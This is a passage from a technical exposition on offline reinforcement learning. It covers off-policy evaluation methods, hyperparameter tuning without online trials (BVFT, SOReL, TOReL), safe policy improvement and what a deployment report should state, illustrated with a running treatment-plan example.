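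Memory also had mixed effects. Without access to past observations, NEUBAY's average score fell from 43.2 to 1.3 on the four AntMaze tasks where it had any success, and from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion. On NeoRL, it rose slightly, from 64.7 to 66.8.

After H simulated steps, the algorithm adds a learned estimate of all later rewards. Without the penalty, this estimate is often much too high, and short simulations suffer most because discounting multiplies the error by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, 95% of the error remains after five steps but only 13% after 200. NEUBAY therefore runs long simulations, often 64 to 512 steps, and stops when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. With a stricter limit, set at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the log, scores fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets.

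The stopping rule subtracts nothing from the reward, but it still limits how far the planner relies on poorly known parts of the model. NEUBAY also mixes logged records into policy training, and the paper describes using a large share of them as a softer form of regularisation. The experiments therefore support planning without an explicit penalty when these safeguards are in place.

Fellows and colleagues likewise report that pessimistic methods can beat their more general Bayesian planner on standard benchmarks, which usually have limited coverage. With more varied data, their planner could improve substantially on the logged behaviour. On part of one dataset, it achieved nearly 1.5 times the return of the best policy used to collect the data.

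For each dataset, the researchers tuned two of NEUBAY's settings by running the resulting policies in the true environment. They say this is common practice, including for the pessimistic methods in the comparison. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well someone could choose between these methods using only logged data.

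## Testing, tuning and deciding whether to deploy

An online learner can measure a policy's value by running it, but an offline planner has to estimate it from logged episodes in which a different policy chose the actions. This is called off-policy evaluation. Both the choice of settings and the decision to deploy depend on the estimate.

A developer can test an image classifier by setting aside 1,000 labelled images and counting its mistakes on them. This gives the error rate to within 0.043 with 95% confidence, however the classifier was built. Jiang and Xie regard this kind of bound as the basis of all supervised learning, and ask what could replace it when the data come from a policy other than the one being tested.

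### Importance sampling and the curse of horizon

The closest equivalent is importance sampling, which multiplies each episode's return by a weight and averages the results. The weight is the product, over all steps, of

π(a|s) / μ(a|s),

where π is the policy under evaluation and μ is the logging policy. An episode that π would produce twice as often as μ therefore counts double. The transition probabilities cancel out of the ratio, so the method needs no model and no value function. It does need the logging probabilities, and the logging policy must sometimes take every action that π would take.

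For new-x in the example log, each of its 45 episodes has a weight of 1/(0.05 × 0.90) = 22.2, and all other episodes have a weight of 0. The estimate is 32 × 22.2/1,000 = 0.71, the same as the observed rate. Even if the logging probabilities were known exactly, the number of new-x episodes would vary by chance, and a log with 55 of them and 39 successes would give 0.87. Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the sum of the weights instead and gives 39/55 = 0.71. For new-x, it reduces the standard error from about 0.12 to 0.07.

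Jiang and Xie show that importance sampling can fail even on easy problems. Their example has one state and two actions, a and b, which both lead back to that state. The logging policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. Suppose there are 1,000 logged episodes of 20 steps, action a succeeds 70% of the time, and an episode's return is its share of successful steps. The goal is to estimate the value of "always a". About 10,000 logged steps used a, so averaging their outcomes estimates this value with a standard error of about 0.005.

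Importance sampling can use an episode only if all 20 of its actions were a. The probability of that is 1 in 2²⁰, and the episode then has a weight of 2²⁰. In 99.9% of logs with 1,000 episodes, no episode qualifies and the estimate is 0. In nearly all the others, exactly one qualifies and the estimate is about 734, although the true value cannot exceed 1. The estimator is unbiased, since its average over all possible logs is 0.70, and it converges to 0.70 as the log grows, but neither property makes an estimate from 1,000 episodes useful. When no episode qualifies, the usual standard error is also 0, so it doesn't show that the estimate is unreliable.

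Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. As in their earlier error bound, the squared error grows like C_A^H, where C_A is the largest single-step ratio. Weighted versions have much the same problem, and so do doubly robust versions, which use an estimated value function to reduce the variance. The method works well when the new policy is close to the old one. For example, if C_A = 1.05, C_A^H is only 2.7 over 20 steps.

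It also works well for one-step decisions. Companies use it for these, and often add a little randomness to their systems so that the log will be useful later. If 5% of the decisions in the running example had been made by choosing randomly among the four plans, each plan would have had a probability of at least 1.25%, and no weight could have exceeded 80, compared with the weight of 200 for new-y in the actual log.

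### Weighting steps instead of episodes

In the one-state example, the concentrability coefficient C for "always a" is only 2, because half the logged steps used a. Methods that use the state can depend on C instead of 2²⁰.

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates a policy's value from logged data by learning the values of state-action pairs through repeated regression. Its guarantee requires Bellman completeness and a log that covers the state-action pairs the policy visits at each step.

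Marginalised importance sampling keeps the idea of weights but gives one to each state-action pair:

w(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a),

the policy's occupancy divided by the data distribution. The value of the policy is then the average of w · r over the log, divided by 1 − γ. In the one-state example, w is 2 for a and 0 for b, so the estimate uses all 10,000 records of a.

In longer processes the planner doesn't know w, because the occupancy depends on the transition probabilities. It can find w from a balance condition. A policy's visits to each pair must equal its visits there at the start plus those that arrive from earlier pairs. With the correct weights, every function f therefore satisfies

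E[f(s₀, π)] + E_D[ w(s, a) · (γf(s′, π) − f(s, a)) ] / (1 − γ) = 0,

where f(s, π) is the average of f over the actions π would take in s. The planner has a class W of candidate weights and a class F of test functions. It chooses the weights for which the largest violation over F is smallest. Like the earlier use of density ratios to choose a policy, this method doesn't need completeness. The guarantee instead requires that W contain the correct weights and F contain Q^π.

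W can sometimes contain useful weights even when the density ratio is infinite. In the earlier dose example, a weight of 1 on every record gives the right answer for dose 1, which does not appear in the log, if success rates follow a straight line.

| Method | What it assumes | Coverage factor in the squared error | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Known logging probabilities | C_A^H | Useless for long episodes unless the policies are similar |
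| Fitted Q-evaluation | Bellman completeness for the policy | C | Estimates can diverge |
| Marginalised importance sampling | W contains the weights, F contains Q^π | C, if the weights are scaled to average 1 | Searching two classes at once is hard with neural networks |

A related version of the third method swaps the roles, fitting a value function and using the weights as tests. It can also produce an interval for the policy's value from the lowest and highest starting values among the functions that pass all the tests. Jiang and Xie point out that this interval is valid with high probability whenever F contains Q^π. If W lacks the correct weights, the interval may be wide, but the guarantee still holds. This guarantee makes the method attractive for deployment decisions, although the optimisation problem has kept it from becoming popular.

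Whichever method the planner uses, it shouldn't test a policy on the same records it used to select it. The planner chose new-y because it succeeded in four of five episodes, so those episodes will always make it look good. Five fresh episodes would produce 1.5 successes on average. Splitting the example log into separate halves for selection and testing would leave only two or three new-y episodes in each, so the test of a plan that rarely appears in the log may be too imprecise to support a decision.

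### Choosing between two value functions

Offline planners have many settings, such as the size of a network, the strength of a penalty and the number of training rounds. In ordinary prediction, a developer can try several values and keep whichever gives the lowest error on held-out data, but offline planning has no equally reliable test.

Jiang and Xie note that the standard methods require further assumptions even when the planner has only two candidate value functions and one of them is exactly right. Fitted Q-evaluation and methods that minimise the Bellman error need a class that contains the exact Bellman update of each candidate, and marginalised importance sampling needs a class of weights.

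Checking the fit on held-out records doesn't settle the choice either. In the earlier example, where one state leads at random to either of two others, the wrong values (0.5, 0.75, 0.25) fit the recorded outcomes better than the true values (0.5, 1, 0), even with unlimited data. Fitted Q-evaluation can score the resulting policies, but it has settings of its own, and choosing them raises the same problem.

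BVFT, the algorithm from *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, solves the two-candidate problem by using the candidates to simplify the process:

1. Round the values of both functions to a grid with spacing ε.
2. Put two state-action pairs in the same group if they have the same two rounded values.
3. For each candidate, compute the target for every record (the reward plus the candidate's value at the next state) and average the targets within each group.
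4. Choose the candidate that is closer to its own group averages.

In the example, the three states have the value pairs (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0.75) and (0, 0.25), so each is its own group. Both functions' targets average 0.5, 1 and 0 in these groups. The true function matches these averages exactly, while the wrong function is off by 0.25 in two states, so BVFT picks the true function. Averaging the targets removes the randomness that distorted the simpler comparison.

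This would still work if each state stood for a million different screen images, because there would still be only three groups. In general there are about (V_max/ε)² groups, regardless of the number of states. Grouping also prevents the divergence seen in fitted Q-evaluation, since averaging within groups never increases the largest error. With more than two candidates, BVFT compares them in pairs and keeps the candidate whose worst result across its pairs is best. The number of records needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

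But BVFT requires an unusual coverage condition. A group can contain pairs with equal values but different futures, and BVFT in effect evaluates the policy in a simplified process that mixes those futures. Suppose the policy visits state A and never state B, but A and B are equally common in the log and fall into the same group. B leads to a state R, where the logging policy almost never took the action that the new policy would take, so this action at R makes up 0.1% of the records for that step. This poor coverage doesn't matter in the real process, because the policy never reaches R. But in the simplified process the policy reaches R half the time, so its C is at least 0.5/0.001 = 500.

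The log must cover the policy in the simplified process for every pair of candidates, a condition that is hard to interpret, let alone check. The original paper assumed that the log covers every individual transition. This is sufficient because mixing transitions can't make a next state more likely than it was under the transition that made it most likely. Ordinary coverage can't replace these conditions in general, because Foster and colleagues proved that realizability and a small C are not enough.

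### Tuning with online trials

Many researchers choose settings by running the trained policies, as NEUBAY's developers did. Fellows and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers train offline, test online, adjust the settings and train again. They point out that this cycle uses the online interaction that offline planning is meant to avoid, and that published results often don't document it.

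Testing even a few plans can supply more evidence about the new ones than the log does. Suppose three penalty settings lead to usual-x, new-x and new-y on the example log, and a developer runs each plan 100 times. New-x will probably have the highest success rate. But the developer now has 200 trials of the two new plans, four times as many as the 50 in the log. A paper that reported only the final policy's success rate would credit the offline method with what the developer learned from the trials.

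### SOReL and TOReL

Fellows and colleagues designed two methods to tune from the log alone. SOReL is their Bayesian planner, which, like NEUBAY, trains a policy on episodes simulated by an ensemble of models. It chooses its settings in two stages:

- For the models, it looks for a low posterior information loss, which in their theory bounds the policy's gap. With normally distributed predictions, this loss is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance between models. SOReL requires the two parts to be about equal, because a large error with little disagreement means that the models are confident and wrong.
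- For the policy, it picks the settings with the highest predicted value, defined as the median return over simulated episodes.

The spread of simulated returns then indicates how far to trust the prediction.

They tested SOReL on five simulated control tasks, using increasing amounts of their broad-coverage data. They ran each policy in the true environment only to check its predicted return. The table compares SOReL's average absolute error in predicted return with that of fitted Q-evaluation on two robot tasks. For Half-Cheetah, it includes only the dataset sizes at which SOReL's calibration check passed.

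| Task | SOReL | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 120 | 470 |
| Hopper | 70 | 550 |

Fitted Q-evaluation often overestimated returns or became unstable on small datasets. When SOReL erred on such datasets, it tended to underestimate returns. Across policy settings, predicted and true returns correlated at 0.93 on Half-Cheetah and 0.70 on Hopper.

SOReL also failed in some cases, and its diagnostics detected most of these failures. On small Half-Cheetah datasets, the error and variance did not match, and the predictions were unreliable. On Hopper, the error and variance matched, but the range of simulated returns stayed wide even with more data. Either result would give a planner reason not to deploy.

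Poor coverage makes errors harder to detect. On the example log, the large error about new-y barely affects the averaged loss, so the calibration check could pass. Under a uniform prior, new-y's posterior median is 0.74, against 0.71 for new-x, so choosing the highest predicted value would select new-y. Its 95% range, 0.36 to 0.96, is wide enough to be a warning but excludes the true rate of 0.30. Fellows and colleagues accept that value estimates are biased when coverage is limited.

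TOReL applies the same tuning procedure to other planners. It fits its own models and uses their predicted returns only to rank settings, since the predictions may be far off in absolute terms. The tests covered four existing planners, two of which learn models. Predicted and true returns had a strong, statistically significant correlation on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. Ten tasks allowed a comparison with other evaluation methods. TOReL achieved such a correlation on six of them, fitted Q-evaluation on four, importance sampling and a doubly robust method on one each, and a marginalised method called DualDICE on none. The other methods had an advantage, because their own settings came from earlier online tuning.

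A tuner that learned from online trials needed between 5,000 and 36,000 extra environment steps to match TOReL on four datasets, and it didn't match TOReL on a fifth dataset within the budget. These results are encouraging for tuning without trials, but the comparisons of selected settings have no error bars because repeating about 2,000 training runs would have taken too much computation. The correlation was also weak or uncertain on 10 of the 28 tasks, and someone with a single log can't tell whether their task is one of them.

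### Guarantees relative to the existing policy

A hospital or company considering a new policy already has one in use. It may care more about whether the change could make things worse than about how far the new policy is from an unknown optimum. The goal of safe policy improvement is to return a policy that, with high probability, is at least as good as the existing one.

This comparison is easier if the existing policy produced the log, because the data then cover that policy. Its average return can also be estimated directly from the log, without off-policy evaluation. The example log has 609 successes in 1,000 episodes, which gives an estimate of 0.609, and the true value is 0.598.

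Jiang and Xie describe a method by Bhardwaj and colleagues that applies pessimism to the difference between two policies. Among the models M that fit the log, it considers the one least favourable to the change, and solves

maximise over π: min over M of [ V(π, M) − V(π_ref, M) ],

where π_ref is the existing policy. Keeping π_ref always scores exactly 0, whichever model is true. The chosen policy therefore scores at least 0, and if the true model is in the set, it is at least as good as π_ref. The method can also compete with any other policy that the log covers well. If the reference is the logging policy, that part needs no additional coverage assumption.

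Estimating the difference between two policies' values removes errors that both share. Usual-x and the existing policy take the same actions in 90% of episodes, so an error in usual-x's success rate changes the difference between them by only a tenth as much. Jiang and Xie add that differences can be numerically easier to optimise than the values themselves.

On the example log, this method would keep the existing policy. The version space from the section on lower confidence bounds includes a model in which all four plans succeed 60.9% of the time. Under that model, no policy improves on the existing one, so no change has a guaranteed benefit. By contrast, maximising the lower confidence bound selected usual-x, which is in fact better than the existing policy by 0.002. If the same logging policy continued and the observed rates settled at their true values, the version space would exclude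 the equal-rates model after about 1,800 episodes, and the method would start making small changes to the policy.

The guarantee still requires the set to contain the true model, so a poor model class or hidden confounding can invalidate it. It also requires the logging policy to be the one still in use. If staff have improved their practice since the log ended, a policy that beats the old average may be worse than what patients receive now.

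### What limited new interaction restores

If the log can't justify deployment, a small trial may. To have an 80% chance of detecting the true difference of 0.10 between new-x and usual-x at the 5% significance level, a new trial would need about 700 patients, half on each plan. A planner who trusted the log could reuse its 900 usual-x and 45 new-x episodes and add only about 160 patients, all on new-x. This smaller trial relies on conditions having stayed the same since the log, and on clinicians not having chosen new-x for unrecorded reasons. A trial with its own control group needs more patients but avoids both assumptions.

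Xie and colleagues observe that many applications fall between purely offline and purely online learning because they have logged data and a limited budget for experiments. Some research uses logged data to speed up an online learner, and some adds a small number of experiments to an offline planner. The online and offline methods are closely related. Like the pessimistic offline planner, the online learner that Xie and colleagues analyse keeps every function with a small Bellman error on its data, but it acts on the function that predicts the highest return instead of the lowest.

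A log that covers the best plan well can also make deliberate experiments unnecessary, because even a greedy learner is then unlikely to overlook that plan. A greedy learner always follows the plan with the highest observed rate and updates the rates after every patient. Starting from the example log, it tries new-y. The first patient's treatment fails with probability 0.70, in which case new-y's observed rate falls to 4/6, or 0.67, and the learner switches to new-x. The learner corrects overestimates this way, but not underestimates, because it doesn't return to a plan that looks bad. If new-x had succeeded in 27 or fewer of its 45 logged episodes, which has a probability of about 10%, the learner would probably have settled on usual-x. With 450 logged episodes of new-x, the probability of an observed rate this low is below 1 in 10,000.

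Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, state a regret bound based on this idea for problems in which the learner sees only noisy signals of the true state. In their analysis, regret comes from planning errors, errors in the model's predictions about the best policy, and errors in its predictions about the policy the learner is running. New data correct the last kind of error. To control errors about the best policy, their standard algorithm sometimes acts at random, and its regret over T steps is of order T^(3/4).

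If the learner also has N_off logged trajectories from a policy that covers the best one, it can be greedy from the start. Its regret is then of order

√T + c*T/√N_off,

ignoring logarithms and factors of 1 − γ. Here c* is the largest ratio between a model's error on the best policy's trajectories and its error on the logged ones. Once N_off reaches (c*)²T, regret is of order √T with no deliberate exploration.

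For T = 10,000 and c* = 20, the required log has four million trajectories. With only 40,000 trajectories, the second term is 1,000, the same as T^(3/4), so the log doesn't improve the rate. Because c* compares whole trajectories, it may grow quickly with their length, as importance weights do.

The result also needs strong assumptions. For every state and action, the next state must have some minimum probability of being drawn from one common distribution, so that the effects of mistakes fade. This excludes traps such as the one in the combination lock, and irreversible harm to a patient. Every possible signal must also have a minimum probability density in every state. Errors from approximate planning add terms proportional to T, and only more computation can shrink these terms. Under these conditions, a learner can use the log to regain sublinear regret without exploration, but only if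 it keeps recording outcomes and updating its model.

This is consistent with the earlier negative result of Xie and colleagues, which concerns a distribution that exists but that the learner has no data from. In Tan and Xu's setting, the learner has data that cover the best policy, and the dynamics make exploration easier.

### What a report on an offline policy should state

Most of the assumptions behind an offline policy can't be inferred from its estimated value, so the people deciding whether to deploy it need to see them separately. The table lists six items, with entries for a proposal to replace current practice with new-x in the running example.

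| Item | What to state | Entry for new-x |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | The policy that the new one must beat, its observed value, and whether it is still in use | Current practice, 609 successes in 1,000 episodes |
| Coverage evidence | Records that match the new policy at every step, estimated C, and how many people or sites produced the records | 45 episodes, C of about 22, number of clinicians to be added |
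| Class assumptions | The function or model class, whether the guarantee needs realizability or completeness, and the reasons for believing it | Four separate success rates, with no generalisation between plans |
| Representativeness | Why people chose the logged actions, what has changed since, and how much hidden confounding would reverse the conclusion | New-x's observed advantage over usual-x could disappear at Λ of about 1.3, even without sampling error |
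| Interval | A range for the new policy's value, the method used, and whether it allows for the number of policies compared and for dependent records | 0.47 to 0.95, allowing for four plans but assuming independent episodes |
| Tuning | Every setting tried, the measure used to choose between them, which records it used, and any online trials | Four plans compared on the full log, no separate test records, no online trials |

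The entries for new-x support a trial but not a full replacement of current practice. Its interval includes values well below 0.609, and modest confounding could explain its apparent advantage.
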